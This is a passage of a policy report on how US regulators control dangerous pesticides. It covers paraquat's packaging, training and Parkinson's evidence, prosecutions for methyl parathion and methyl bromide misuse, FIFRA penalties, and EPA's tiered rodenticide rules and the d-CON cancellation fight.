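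In 2016 EPA ordered four changes, which companies and applicators put into effect between 2017 and 2020:

- **Training.** Applicators must take a course on paraquat, in addition to their ordinary certification, and repeat it every three years.
- **Handling.** Only certified applicators may use paraquat, and supervised workers no longer can. "Use" includes mixing and loading it, moving or storing opened containers, cleaning equipment and disposing of leftovers.
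- **Packaging.** New closed-system containers are designed to release paraquat only into application equipment, so that nobody can easily pour it into a bottle.
- **Warnings.** As Lamb County Leader News' *REMINDER* told Texas growers, the new labels explain the danger in English and Spanish and carry the words "ONE SIP CAN KILL".

Unlike the other three changes, the packaging does not depend on people remembering or obeying a rule. It also protects people whom EPA could never train, such as a child who finds a bottle in a garage. EPA has used packaging for a similar purpose with household rat poisons.

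It is harder to check whether applicators have taken the training. Paraquat's manufacturers developed the course and EPA approved it, but the agency has no list of who has completed it. Applicators keep their own certificates and show them to state officials on request, and the training providers give their records only to state regulators. EPA therefore can't match paraquat buyers against the people who have taken the course.

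### What the death counts can prove

EPA says it has received no reports of paraquat deaths since the 2016 measures took effect. Before then, accidental swallowing killed about one person a year. If deaths had continued at that rate and occurred independently, the chance of having none in five years would be less than 1%. So if the count is complete, chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

It is uncertain whether accidental deaths stopped once the new containers replaced the old ones. An EPA-funded poster by the Pesticide Educational Resources Collaborative (2023) counts 19 deaths from accidental swallowing since 2000, two more than EPA's figure. The extra deaths may have occurred before the replacement, or the two counts may have used different sources. EPA also learns of many deaths only if the manufacturer hears of them first, so a lack of reports does not prove that there were no deaths.

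Even a complete count could not show how much each of the four measures contributed, because they all took effect over the same few years. The packaging most directly addresses the way people died, but nobody tested it separately. The measures also did not end accidental exposure. An analysis by the Environmental Working Group (EWG), which campaigns for a ban, found 18 cases in Pennsylvania between 2018 and 2023. In March 2026, about 60 gallons of paraquat fell from a truck in Dorris, California, and officials told about 600 residents to stay indoors.

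### The dispute over Parkinson's disease

The argument over whether paraquat contributes to Parkinson's disease concerns repeated small exposures over many years, which a trained applicator can have without ever spilling the product. Parkinson's is an incurable brain disorder that gradually impairs movement. Much of the research on people who spray paraquat comes from the Agricultural Health Study, a long-running federal study of licensed applicators and their families in Iowa and North Carolina.

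In 2011 Tanner and colleagues reported that applicators in that study who had used paraquat were more than 2.5 times as likely to develop Parkinson's as those who had not. In 2020 Shrestha and colleagues published an update of the wider study and found no association overall, but among people with a previous head injury, those who had applied paraquat were more than three times as likely to develop the disease.

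Each side tends to cite only the part of the 2020 result that supports its position. On its paraquat web page, EPA reports that the update found no association and failed to replicate the 2011 finding, but does not mention head injuries. A research summary attached to EWG's *Former EPA Officials Urge Paraquat Ban*, a letter from former senior EPA staff, gives only the head-injury result. The overall finding deserves more weight, because searching many subgroups will turn up some strong associations by chance. The head-injury result is still worth following up, because a head injury could make the brain more vulnerable to a toxic chemical.

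Studies of people living near treated fields suggest that paraquat may increase the risk of Parkinson's. Paul and colleagues (2024) found that people who lived or worked near paraquat applications in three Californian farming counties had roughly twice the risk. The state's records of pesticide use let researchers estimate exposure without relying on people's memories. But neighbours of farms that spray paraquat are often exposed to other pesticides too, which makes it difficult to separate their effects.

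Tangamorsuksan and colleagues (2018) pooled 13 earlier human studies and estimated a 64% increase in risk, while Vaccari and colleagues (2019) pooled 10 and estimated 24%. Both reviews appeared before the 2020 update, whose result would probably lower their estimates.

Animal experiments make it plausible that paraquat causes Parkinson's disease. Mice injected with paraquat lost the dopamine-producing brain cells that people with Parkinson's lose, and higher doses killed more cells. Later experiments found similar damage in mice that swallowed paraquat, and detected the chemical in the brains of mice that breathed it. These results show how paraquat could cause the disease, but not whether a farmer or neighbour is exposed to enough of it. In November 2026, SEJ's *New Paraquat Research Again Points To Parkinson's Link* drew attention to further preliminary findings of brain damage.

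EPA has reviewed hundreds of studies and says it "has not found a clear link" between Parkinson's and paraquat used according to the label. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Syngenta, for decades one of the main manufacturers, has said there is "no credible evidence" that paraquat causes the disease. Farmworker, environmental and Parkinson's groups dispute EPA's reading in Earthjustice's *EPA Ignores the Science Linking Widely Used Herbicide to Parkinson’s Disease*.

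The two sides disagree partly about how much proof to demand. The evidence does not establish that paraquat causes Parkinson's in the people who use it, but it is too substantial to dismiss. FIFRA's test is unreasonable risk, so EPA could act on a probable hazard without proving that paraquat causes the disease, if it judged the product's benefits too small to justify the risk. In 2017 EPA listed Parkinson's among the illnesses that might become less common if people were exposed to less pesticide, although it did not single out paraquat.

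### Controlling exposure in the field

In a 2021 decision, EPA restricted how people apply paraquat, because training them not to put it in drinks bottles does little to reduce how much they breathe in. Anyone treating more than 80 acres in a day must work in an enclosed cab, and those treating less need either a cab or a respirator. EPA banned backpack and handgun sprayers and required buffers around homes for aerial spraying. Workers must stay out of treated fields for 48 hours, or for seven days where growers have used paraquat to dry out cotton.

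These rules address spray and residue, but paraquat might also evaporate from a field after the applicator has left. In January 2024 Syngenta, under its duty to report new evidence of harm, sent EPA a laboratory study that measured a higher vapour pressure than the agency had assumed, so more of the chemical could turn to gas. Neighbours with no certificate or protective equipment could breathe the vapour even if the applicator followed every direction on the label.

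EPA finished reviewing Syngenta's study in March 2024. In November 2025 it concluded that it was less certain than before about how much paraquat evaporates, and said it would order the manufacturers to produce more data. By 30 June 2026 it had issued the order, which requires field tests (EPA 2026, announcement of a public meeting on paraquat). Almost two and a half years had passed since Syngenta submitted the study, and growers could keep spraying paraquat while the manufacturers ran the tests.

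In January 2026 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that manufacturers would have to prove that current uses of paraquat were safe in real-world conditions. Critics saw this as another delay. In Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *“New science” isn’t needed to ban paraquat in the U.S.*, three advocacy groups argued that EPA already had enough credible research to ban paraquat. The field tests should show how much paraquat reaches the air around a farm, but they can't determine whether that amount causes Parkinson's.

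### Syngenta's exit and the calls for a ban

On 3 March 2026, Syngenta (2026) announced that it would stop making paraquat by the end of June. It blamed competition from cheaper generic producers and said paraquat accounted for less than 1% of its global sales. Its announcement did not mention the several thousand US lawsuits it faced from people who say its paraquat gave them Parkinson's (Gillam, *Syngenta Will Stop Making Paraquat*, 2026). Syngenta planned to end sales by 31 December, or earlier if supplies ran out (Farms.com, *Syngenta Stops Herbicide Production*, 2026).

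Syngenta's exit does not take paraquat off the market, because other companies hold registrations. EWG's *Syngenta exits paraquat production, but other manufacturers will continue supplying it* (2026) found that Syngenta's brand made up only about half of the paraquat products applied in California from 2017 to 2021. The exit could also disrupt user training, because in January 2026 EPA's training page linked to only one course, Syngenta's. States and other organisations may offer their own courses if EPA approves them.

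Some states have moved faster than EPA. Vermont announced the first state ban in June 2026. California uses more paraquat than any other state. A law had forced regulators there to re-evaluate it, and they found possible links to thyroid problems and birth defects, as well as a risk to birds. The LA Times' *California to phase out paraquat, a powerful weedkiller* (2026) reported that the manufacturers cancelled their California registrations one by one between April and 6 August rather than submit new data. Existing stocks may remain in use for up to two years.

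The California Farm Bureau said that growers would lose an important tool and face higher costs. Similar objections may be more persuasive in the Midwest. Lawmakers in 13 states have proposed bans or restrictions on paraquat, but Nozicka (2026) found in *This Iowa senator living with Parkinson's wants to ban paraquat weed killer* that attempts to outlaw it had failed across the Midwest.

The former EPA officials argue in their letter that the agency has already imposed "virtually every risk mitigation measure" and that people still get hurt. They say farmers have safer, effective alternatives, and that more than 70 countries have banned paraquat, including China, which makes most of it. One signatory, James Jones, ran EPA's chemical safety office when it ordered the 2016 measures. When the agency announced its new certification rule that December, he said better training would help people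 use restricted products safely (EPA (2016), *EPA Requires Stronger Standards for Applying the Riskiest Pesticides*).

The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network renewed its call for state and national bans on paraquat on 16 November 2026, citing Parkinson's as a main reason (Aidala, *Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network Calls for State and National Governments*, 2026). EPA held its public meeting on paraquat on 3 December, having promised it for that summer. Farm industry representatives, Parkinson's organisations and a lawyer who sues pesticide companies took part, and the lawyer praised the openness of the discussion (SEJ, *EPA Meets With Farm, Health Advocates Over Paraquat And Parkinson’s*, 2026). The next day, three Parkinson's organisations asked the agency to set a clear timeline for action (The Michael J. Fox Foundation, *Parkinson's Groups Urge EPA to Set Clear Timeline for Paraquat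 Action*, 2026).

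## Methyl parathion and methyl bromide: enforcing the label against users

Restrictions like those on paraquat have little effect unless someone can punish the people who ignore them. FIFRA makes this possible mainly by banning the use of a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its labeling. In 1978, Congress added exceptions for low-risk departures from the labeling, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

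Methyl parathion is a farm insecticide that was used mostly on cotton. In the 1990s, a certified cotton grower could legally spray it at half the labelled dose, or against an unlisted insect, unless the label prohibited this. But the grower would have broken federal law by spraying it in a kitchen at any dose, because the label allowed its use only on certain crops in open fields.

The label's distances and waiting times also bind the user. In 2010 a licensed applicator in Utah put Fumitoxin pellets, which release the poisonous gas phosphine, into rodent burrows about seven feet from a family's house, although the label required at least 15 feet. The gas killed two girls, aged four years and 15 months. McClary and Goldstein (2017), who both worked as lawyers for EPA's criminal enforcement office, recount the case in *FIFRA at 40* as part of an argument for heavier penalties. They also describe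 a California grower who made his workers keep thinning pear trees during and just after spraying, although the label required them to stay out for 12 hours. The court fined him $1,000.

The misuse offence covers only registered products. An uncertified man treated more than 130 rooms of an Omaha hotel with a home-made bedbug killer he called "Beetlejuice". The product had no approved label to violate, and he pleaded guilty to distributing an unregistered pesticide instead.

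### Cotton poison in the kitchen

Methyl parathion attacks the nervous system, and EPA restricted it in 1978 because of the danger to people and birds. Sunlight, water and microbes break it down quickly in a field, but indoors it can last for years. It was also cheap, and EPA's *Illegal Indoor Use of Methyl Parathion* (1997) suggests that its persistence attracted people who wanted to kill cockroaches, because they seldom had to spray again.

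The Los Angeles Times' *'Roach Men' Left Toxic Trail* describes the sprayers as mostly retired people earning extra money in poor neighbourhoods. One of them, Paul Walls Sr., a former shipyard worker on the Mississippi coast, left cards with drawings of dead cockroaches. Farmers were supposed to mix one part of the insecticide with 99 parts of water, but one investigator said that sprayers used a mixture 20 times as strong and applied it to closets, dishes and toys.

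The sprayers had little trouble buying methyl parathion. EPA knew of at least one in Mississippi who held a private applicator's card, so a dealer could lawfully sell him the product. The card covered only farm use, but nothing at the point of sale showed where he planned to spray. A Memphis sprayer named Kelly also had the necessary permit, according to the law firm Honigman. His indictment, summarised in EPA's *Two Tennessee Men Arrested on Pesticide Charges* (1998), alleged that he had bought at least 280 gallons in Mississippi over about four years.

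Others relied on middlemen. The U.S. Department of Justice charged a Mississippi man with conspiring to supply Reuben Brown, who sprayed homes in Chicago. In Alexandria, Louisiana, another man sold about 62 gallons directly to the tenants of a low-income apartment complex. EPA's *Mississippi Man Pleads Guilty to Illegal Pesticide Use* (1998) reports that tests later found methyl parathion in 80 of the complex's roughly 96 apartments.

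EPA learned of the first large outbreak in December 1994, when Ohio health officials warned that hundreds of homes in Lorain County might be contaminated. Some EPA staff thought it was an isolated case, but others suspected a wider trade. The agency sent undercover investigators to a Chicago street market, where they found only vague leads.

Mississippi officials cited Walls in 1996, and one official says he warned Walls outside the courthouse that he could kill somebody. The federal response began only that autumn, after one of Walls's customers complained to a newspaper reporter and then to the state. Walls had sprayed her dentures while they lay beside her bed. Her doctors, who knew nothing about the insecticide, had told her she was allergic to the dentures.

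Officials went on to test nearly 6,000 homes in seven states. EPA and the states moved about 4,000 people out while crews cleaned their homes, which often meant replacing carpets, cabinets and furniture. In Jackson County, Mississippi, eight day care centres, a restaurant and two hotels had to close.

Cleaning up 233 homes in Lorain County cost about $18.5 million, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of Controls Over Emergency Removal Actions at Methyl Parathion Sites* (1997). That is about $79,000 a home, including relocating 869 people. Walls had charged one couple $45 for his services. By September 1997 EPA had committed another $36.1 million in Mississippi, $17.8 million in Louisiana and $5.5 million in Illinois. The Los Angeles Times expected the total to pass $100 million.

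The harm to health is less certain than the cost. Residents reported severe nausea and vomiting, but many of those who moved out seemed healthy. By late 1997 officials had privately looked into as many as six deaths but had not formally linked any to the spraying. EPA at first chose which families to move by measuring residues on surfaces in their homes. In Ohio those residues had matched the levels in residents' urine, but elsewhere they did not, so in May 1997 the agency switched to urine tests.

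### Prosecuting the sprayers and changing the product

Walls received six and a half years in prison, which the Los Angeles Times called the longest sentence a federal judge had ever imposed for environmental crimes. Most FIFRA crimes carry no more than a year, but prosecutors could add up the counts, and in Memphis they convicted Kelly on 20. Brown pleaded guilty to two counts and got two years, according to EPA's *Chicago Man Sentenced for Pesticide Misuse* (1997). EPA's *Louisiana Resident Sentenced for Illegal Methyl Parathion Application* reports that a Louisiana sprayer also got two years on two counts and that the court ordered him to repay $2,189,000 in clean-up costs.

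A small change in the 1978 law probably helped. Congress replaced "a certified applicator" with "an applicator" in the definition of a commercial applicator, so an uncertified person who sprayed restricted products for money could face the penalties for professionals.

Some sprayers said in court that they could barely read and had not understood the warnings. Walls's partner was a preacher, and prosecutors rebutted this defence by calling his parishioners, who testified that he read and discussed passages from the King James Bible. The argument helped Kelly more, since he had learned to use methyl parathion as a boy, before FIFRA existed. Sentencing guidelines recommended at least 41 months, but the judge gave him less because Kelly had not fully appreciated the harm.

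EPA also went back to the manufacturers, which recalled unopened containers of the liquid concentrate, even from farmers, under an agreement that took effect in January 1997. New stock had to come in tamper-resistant, refillable containers that opened only with special equipment. Retailers had to scan a barcode and record each buyer's name, and EPA could see the reports. The sole US manufacturer, Cheminova, agreed to train dealers and farmers.

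The containers and barcodes targeted the sprayers' methods by making it harder for a man with a farm card to fill milk jugs for his customers or to buy from several dealers without leaving a trail. The agreement's other measure, a stronger smell, looks less promising because methyl parathion already smelled of rotten eggs, and one of Brown's customers told the Los Angeles Times that the smell was how she knew it was working.

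### A licensed firm at a holiday resort

On 18 March 2015, two employees of Terminix, one of the largest pest control companies in the United States, fumigated an empty holiday flat on St. John in the US Virgin Islands for wood-boring beetles. They used methyl bromide, an almost odourless gas that EPA had banned for indoor use in 1984. They sealed the flat with plastic sheeting and tape, but the gas seeped into the flat above, where a family of four was staying.

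Two days later all four were in hospital, and three needed ventilators. Doctors first suspected fish poisoning or a different type of pesticide. *Severe Illness from Methyl Bromide Exposure at a Condominium Resort* (Kulkarni, Duncan and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors identified the gas after someone contacted the resort's managers and learned of the fumigation. Six days after the treatment, the air in the family's flat still contained 1.12 parts per million of methyl bromide, more than three times EPA's level of concern for 24-hour exposure. Kulkarni and colleagues identified 37 other people who might have been exposed at the resort, in March or during an earlier fumigation. Six of the 16 they interviewed had symptoms, and four of those six were emergency responders.

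The company had used methyl bromide this way before. In 2016 federal prosecutors charged Terminix and its Virgin Islands subsidiary with applying it twice at the resort, in 12 homes on St. Croix, and in one home on St. Thomas. The earliest treatment was in 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TERMINIX Companies Agree to Pay $10 Million for Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide*.

Both companies pleaded guilty. In November 2017 the court fined each $4.6 million and ordered the subsidiary to pay EPA $1.2 million for the clean-up. It also convicted the branch manager, Jose Rivera, who received 12 months in prison in 2019. He held an applicator's certificate, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Terminix Branch Manager Sentenced for Illegally Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide to Multiple Residence* (2019) says he knew from a university training course that he had to follow the label.

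The companies paid the family far more than they paid in fines. The government told the court that the companies had made full restitution, according to EPA's *Terminix Companies Sentenced for Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide to Residences* (2017), and McClary and Goldstein cite a newspaper report that puts the sum at $87 million.

The plea agreement put the companies on probation for three years and required them to show EPA how they had changed their management and to fund training for other applicators in the islands. Terminix stopped using methyl bromide throughout the United States, even for approved purposes, except in existing government work, according to a law firm's note, *Terminix Pleads Guilty to Illegal Pesticide Applications*. EPA opened cases against two other applicators in Puerto Rico for allegedly treating homes with the gas. Two distributors there paid $210,000 to settle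 charges about missing records and reports, and agreed to train applicators (Fox News' *2 Puerto Rico distributors settle in US toxic pesticide case*).

The methyl parathion cases exposed a weakness in the system for deciding who may buy a restricted product. Some sprayers had no certificate, and others had one meant for farmers. Tighter licensing could have stopped many of them, and Mississippi tightened its procedures afterwards. But tighter licensing would not have stopped Rivera, who had the right qualifications and ignored what he had learned.

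His training did make him easier to convict, because FIFRA's criminal penalties apply to "knowing" violations and a certified manager can hardly claim that he had never heard of the label. Courts also have more remedies against a large firm than against a retired man with a sprayer. A judge can order the firm to change its management and pay for training, while the man has no managers and little money to repay the cost of a clean-up.

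### Inspectors and penalties

State agriculture departments do most of the policing of pesticide misuse. A week after the fumigation in the Virgin Islands, the local environmental department ordered the Terminix branch to stop using methyl bromide, long before any federal charge. EPA pursues few cases criminally. Its guidelines limit criminal investigations to the most serious violators, judged by the harm they caused or risked and by how blameworthy they were.

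A civil penalty is easier to impose because EPA does not have to prove intent. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board (1999) upheld a $2,400 penalty against a Colorado weed-control district that had sold a restricted product to an uncertified applicator, holding that intent did not matter.

The maximum penalty depends on who broke the law. The civil amounts below come from eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*, as it stood in August 2026.

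| Offender | Maximum civil penalty per offence | Maximum criminal penalty under FIFRA |
|---|---|---|
| Registrants | $24,885 | One year in prison and $50,000 |
| Dealers, and commercial applicators of restricted products | $24,885 | One year in prison and $25,000 |
| People who apply only unrestricted products for hire | $2,353 for a first offence, then $3,650 | 30 days in jail and $1,000 |
| Private applicators and householders | $3,650, but only after a written warning or an earlier citation | 30 days in jail and $1,000 |

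A general federal law raises the maximum criminal fines. If nobody dies, an offence that carries a year in prison can bring a fine of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company on each count, and sometimes more if the offender made a large profit. The limit for a farmer in such cases is $5,000. If the offence causes a death, a court can fine an individual up to $250,000, but a farmer still faces no more than 30 days in jail.

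These penalties are low for an environmental law. The highest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426, five times FIFRA's. Other major environmental laws make many knowing violations felonies, but FIFRA's only felony is using or revealing a company's secret formula with intent to defraud.

Between 1989 and 1996, Congress considered adding felony penalties, which the George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations both requested. Terminix, one of the companies that objected, told Congress that commercial applicators were trained and certified and that none had yet been fined the existing maximum. A trade group for pesticide makers opposed a proposal to make knowingly endangering someone a felony, arguing that it could ruin farmers who had injured nobody. Much of the later debate concerned a separate plan to let citizens sue violators, and Congress dropped the tougher penalties.

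### How often do users break the label?

We can't answer this question from criminal cases, because they include only people who got caught and whom prosecutors chose to charge. State inspections would be a better source if the states carried them out and reported them consistently. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded in *EPA's Oversight of State Pesticide Inspections Needs Improvement to Better Ensure Safeguards* (2015) that EPA needed to review state inspection reports more carefully to be confident that inspections were preventing harm.

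Poisoning figures are an indirect measure of label violations. McClary and Goldstein cite a rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 farm workers between 1998 and 2005, 25 times the rate in the general population. The true rate could be much higher because of underreporting. However, workers can also fall ill when everyone has followed the label.

The prosecuted cases better show why people disobey labels. Some of the methyl parathion sprayers may have been unable to read the warnings, and clearer symbols or simpler wording could help people like them. But Rivera knew he had to follow the label. In Florida in 2015, a certified company fumigated a house for termites and did not properly test the air before letting the family back in. A nine-year-old boy suffered severe brain damage. The crew had also entered the house without approved breathing equipment, so even the risk to themselves had not made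 them follow the rules.

Such cases show that a person can understand an instruction and still disobey it, often to save time or money. A survey that measured only whether people read labels would miss this. The cases don't show that most users ignore labels, because growers who follow the label don't appear in court records.

### Policing private places

Much pesticide use happens where no inspector is likely to be. The methyl parathion sprayers may have worked for a decade before EPA noticed, partly because its monitoring concentrated on farms. Terminix misused methyl bromide for more than two years. In Louisiana, a man put a restricted insecticide on deer carcasses for five years to kill coyotes around a private hunting reserve before investigators found about 60 dead animals. A farmer can see when a neighbour's weedkiller has drifted onto his crops, but a tenant with a headache has no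 reason to suspect the cockroach spray. Some of the sprayers' customers sided with them against the investigators. Inspectors also lack the kind of usage records that an AI company can keep when it runs a model on its own servers, though this comparison does not come from the pesticide sources.

A binding label still makes a case much easier to prove once somebody discovers the misuse. Prosecutors had to show that the defendant had knowingly sprayed a farm insecticide inside a house. They did not have to show that methyl parathion had killed or injured anyone, which would have been very difficult when doctors had mistaken the symptoms for flu. Without the misuse offence, they might have had to use laws written for other purposes. Ohio's prosecution of a man who had sprayed more than 200 homes included counts of vandalism.

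The drawback of this simplicity is that the maximum prison term for misuse under FIFRA does not rise with the harm. After the two girls' deaths in Utah, the applicator was convicted of a misdemeanour. In the Florida case, the company's owner and an employee each got 12 months, and the judge said he would have considered a longer sentence if he could have imposed one.

McClary and Goldstein argue that penalties this low do not deter people. Prosecutors are reluctant to spend months on a complicated case that can end only in a misdemeanour, and companies may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Scotts Miracle-Gro sold more than 70 million units of bird food that it had treated with insecticides toxic to birds, and kept selling it for six months after employees warned managers. It paid a $4 million criminal fine in 2012, when EPA estimated the company's worth at about $3 billion.

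McClary and Goldstein's argument is persuasive about prosecutors' incentives, but weaker as evidence about deterrence. A list of people who broke the law cannot show how many others obeyed it for fear of punishment. Sentences are also not always low because of the legal maximum. In the Utah case, the plea agreement recommended six months in jail and six months of home confinement, but the judge gave the applicator probation and community service. A felony law might have changed the judge's view of how serious the offence was, as they suggest, but he could already have imposed jail time and chose not to.

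Firms probably respond to more than the criminal penalty. Terminix gave up methyl bromide nationwide after the government began investigating, and its reported payment to the family was more than nine times its criminal fines. A company with a brand and assets has a reason to supervise its branches because it can lose a lot if its misuse becomes public. This deterrent did not prevent the violations in the Virgin Islands, and it is much weaker for someone who works alone, takes cash and owns little.

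EPA has often responded to serious misuse by changing what users are allowed to buy or do. It required new containers for methyl parathion and later banned Fumitoxin from residential areas after the deaths in Utah. It has been slower with sulfuryl fluoride, the gas used in the Florida case and the only fumigant registered for homes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Measures Can Be Taken to Prevent Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016) recommended changing the gas's labels and checking whether applicators complied. More than seven years later, EPA (2024) announced that it had approved stricter labels. The Florida crew had ignored the old label's instructions on testing the air, so the new labels will protect families only if someone checks that crews follow them.

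## Rat poisons: separate products for consumers and professionals

In 2008 EPA divided the rat and mouse baits used in and around buildings into separate products for households, farms and professional pest controllers. It specified what each product could contain, how companies had to package it and which shops could stock it, but it did not require buyers to hold a certificate. Millions of households use these poisons every year, so training and certifying every user was impractical.

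### Children and owls

EPA had previously relied on the label to protect children. Wherever a child or pet might reach the bait, the label required users to put it in a tamper-resistant station, a box that a mouse can enter but a child can't easily open. But the shops that sold loose pellets rarely stocked the stations, according to EPA's *Rodenticides; Notice of Intent to Cancel Registrations* (2013). From 1999 to 2009, poison centres recorded an average of 15,000 exposures a year among children under six (Recore and Evans, *Rodenticides*, EPA memorandum, 2020).

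Between 1999 and 2005, EPA counted an average of 128 of these children a year with symptoms, about 1% of those exposed, and knew of no deaths. More than 100 pet deaths were reported each year. Industry officials argued that the real danger to public health was the rats, which spread disease. But even children who weren't poisoned could need medical attention. Scientific American's *Rat Poisons Endanger 10,000 Children* cites a 2006 EPA study in which 18,084 of 68,005 exposed children went to a health care facility. Children in low-income families were more likely to come into contact with the bait.

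The threat to wildlife came mainly from second-generation anticoagulants, long-lasting poisons that stop blood from clotting and can kill a rodent after a single night's feeding. The rodent takes several days to die and keeps eating, so its body may contain many times the lethal dose when an owl or fox catches it. A bait station can't prevent this, because rodents leave it after eating the poison. First-generation anticoagulants, such as warfarin, usually take several feedings to kill and don't last as long in the carcass.

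### The rules for each product

In January 2007 EPA proposed making the second-generation anticoagulants restricted-use pesticides. The poultry and livestock industries objected, according to AgroPages' *US finalises rodenticide controls* (2008), and EPA dropped the proposal. The table shows the rules EPA adopted instead, from its *Final Risk Mitigation Decision for Ten Rodenticides* (2008). The farm and professional columns cover products that contain second-generation anticoagulants.

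| Rule | Household products | Farm products | Professional products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-generation anticoagulants | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bait form | No loose bait, such as pellets | Loose bait allowed | Loose bait allowed |
| Bait station | Sold with the bait already inside | Required outdoors above ground, and indoors if children, pets or wildlife could reach the bait | Same as for farm products |
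| Package size | At most 1 lb of bait | At least 8 lb | At least 16 lb |
| Where companies may sell it | General retailers | Farm and tractor stores | Farm and tractor stores, or directly to professionals |
| Where people may use it | Homes | In and around farm buildings only | Homes and other buildings |
| Federal certificate needed to buy it | No | No | No |

Households could still buy six other active ingredients, including warfarin and bromethalin, a nerve poison.

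EPA had also proposed that every household bait station be tamper-resistant. After complaints about the cost, it allowed four grades. The strongest, the only grade for outdoor use, must withstand children, dogs and the weather. The weakest is a disposable indoor station that a child under six should find hard to open, and the manufacturer may certify it without following EPA's test protocol.

### Package sizes and sales channels

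The limit on sales channels applies to the manufacturer, which must control distribution to keep its registration. Second-generation products must not reach grocery, hardware, drug or other general stores. Because these stores don't stock the products, their cashiers don't have to check buyers' certificates.

The minimum package size discourages household buyers even where stores sell them the product. Someone with a few mice has little use for eight pounds of bait but would have to pay for all of it. A farmer with a barn full of rats may want that much anyway, so the rule costs the farmer little. An AI company could similarly offer the public a version of a model without its riskiest capabilities and sell the full version separately to businesses, though this comparison does not come from the pesticide sources.

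These barriers won't stop a determined buyer. Household packages may hold no more than one pound of poison, but a homeowner can buy an eight-pound bucket at a farm store, and then only the label forbids using it in the house. The Missouri Poison Center warns that consumers can still buy far more than the one-pound limit. Because these are not restricted-use products, the federal rules on dealers' records do not apply, so an investigator may find no list of buyers.

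### How d-CON's maker held out

Of the nearly 30 companies that made or marketed rodent poisons in the United States, only Reckitt Benckiser, the maker of d-CON, refused to adopt the new measures. EPA (2013) announced this when the company demanded a hearing. In August 2008 Reckitt had told EPA that the changes would "remove the most effective and affordable rodent control products from consumers' hands", and then asked the agency to begin cancellation proceedings so that the company could defend its products.

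EPA declined. It had given companies until 4 June 2011 to stop shipping the old products, and said it would treat any shipped later as misbranded. Treating them as misbranded would have let EPA seek penalties or seize stock without first ending the registrations. The threat alone led retailers to begin replacing d-CON with competitors' products, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Curtails EPA's Ability* (2011), a note by Reckitt's lawyers.

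Reckitt sued in March 2009. The trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in July 2010. The appeals court held in *Reckitt Benckiser Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Rogers, 2010) that the company did not have to wait for EPA to carry out its threat, which was already costing it money and sales.

In January 2011, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Reckitt in *Reckitt Benckiser, Inc. v. Jackson*. The judge reasoned that the cancellation procedure would serve no purpose if EPA could treat a product as misbranded merely because it no longer met the agency's standards. A company whose first application EPA had refused would be entitled to a hearing, while one that had obeyed the terms of its registration for years would not. Congress had created the procedure in 1964 partly so that companies could dispute the government's view of a product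 without risking prosecution.

### Notice, hearing and burden of proof

To cancel a registration against the company's wishes, EPA must first send a draft notice to the Department of Agriculture and a scientific advisory panel. It must also consult the health department if the product protects public health. The company, or anyone else the cancellation would harm, then has 30 days from the final notice to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. If nobody files a valid request, the cancellation takes effect automatically.

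At the hearing, EPA has to present evidence that the product's risks are unreasonable. If it does, the company must prove that the product still meets FIFRA's standard. This burden of proof favours EPA, but the company benefits from delay because it can keep selling the product until there is a final order. It can then ask a federal appeals court to review that order.

EPA sent out its draft in November 2011 and signed the final notice on 29 January 2013. The notice covered 12 d-CON products, all loose baits sold without a station. Eight contained second-generation anticoagulants.

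EPA relied heavily on the availability of alternatives to loose bait. Most household use was against mice, and for mice, baits in protective stations now cost about the same as loose baits. Stations for rats cost more, but few households used the products against rats. EPA can't refuse a product merely because it is inessential, but alternatives still affect the balance of risks and benefits. Here, loose bait gave households almost no added benefit to justify the extra risk to children. EPA also pointed out that a child who ate a little bait could take in far more poison than food law would allow as a residue, though it used that stricter standard only as a benchmark.

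Reckitt requested a hearing on 6 March 2013, the day before the ban would have taken effect. No company had fought EPA this way in more than 20 years. The two sides also argued about unsold stock, which EPA wanted off the market immediately if it won. In an April motion, Reckitt Benckiser (2013) accused the agency of trying for years to avoid giving it a hearing.

EPA and Reckitt settled on 30 May 2014, before any ruling on whether the products were too dangerous. Reckitt agreed to stop production by the end of the year and shipments to retailers by 31 March 2015. Shops could sell their remaining stock and customers could use it, according to EPA's *Canceling Some d-CON Mouse and Rat Control Products*, so EPA gave up the immediate halt to sales it had planned. In return, EPA (2014) said when it announced the deal, the products would leave the market sooner than if the hearing had continued.

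Shipments ended almost seven years after the 2008 decision and three years and ten months after the deadline that most products met. The hearing process took up less than 15 months of that time. EPA took two years to issue the notice after losing in court, and it might have finished much earlier if it had begun cancellation when Reckitt first asked.

### Fewer exposed children, different poisons

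Recore and Evans found that reports of children's exposure to rodent poisons fell by 46% between 2011 and 2017. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2023) found that reports for children aged five and under fell further, from 6,241 in 2017 to 5,273 in 2021. The 2021 figure is roughly a third of the yearly average before the rules took effect.

The rules cannot explain the whole decline, because reports for people of all ages had been falling since 2004, four years before EPA's decision. Recore and Evans conclude only that the decision "may have contributed". The figures also miss exposures that nobody reported to a poison centre.

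The rules more clearly changed which poisons children came into contact with. Reports involving second-generation anticoagulants declined slowly until 2015 and then dropped faster in 2016 and 2017, just after the last d-CON shipments. Most manufacturers had replaced these ingredients with bromethalin, which has no known antidote, while d-CON chose a first-generation anticoagulant (dvm360, a veterinary news site, covered both changes). CDC's figures for young children show the shift continuing:

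| Type of poison | Reports in 2017 | Reports in 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-generation anticoagulants | 1,700 | 830 | −51% |
| First-generation anticoagulants | 1,288 | 914 | −29% |
| Other types, including bromethalin | 806 | 1,047 | +30% |
| All rodent poisons, including unidentified ones | 6,241 | 5,273 | −16% |

Nearly half of the 2021 reports involved a poison outside the three groups, so the trends for each type are less certain than the total.

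Banning an ingredient should change which poison children swallow, but not necessarily how many children swallow poison. If the rules did reduce that number, the bait stations and the ban on loose pellets were probably the main reasons. As with paraquat, EPA introduced the measures together, so their separate effects are unknown.

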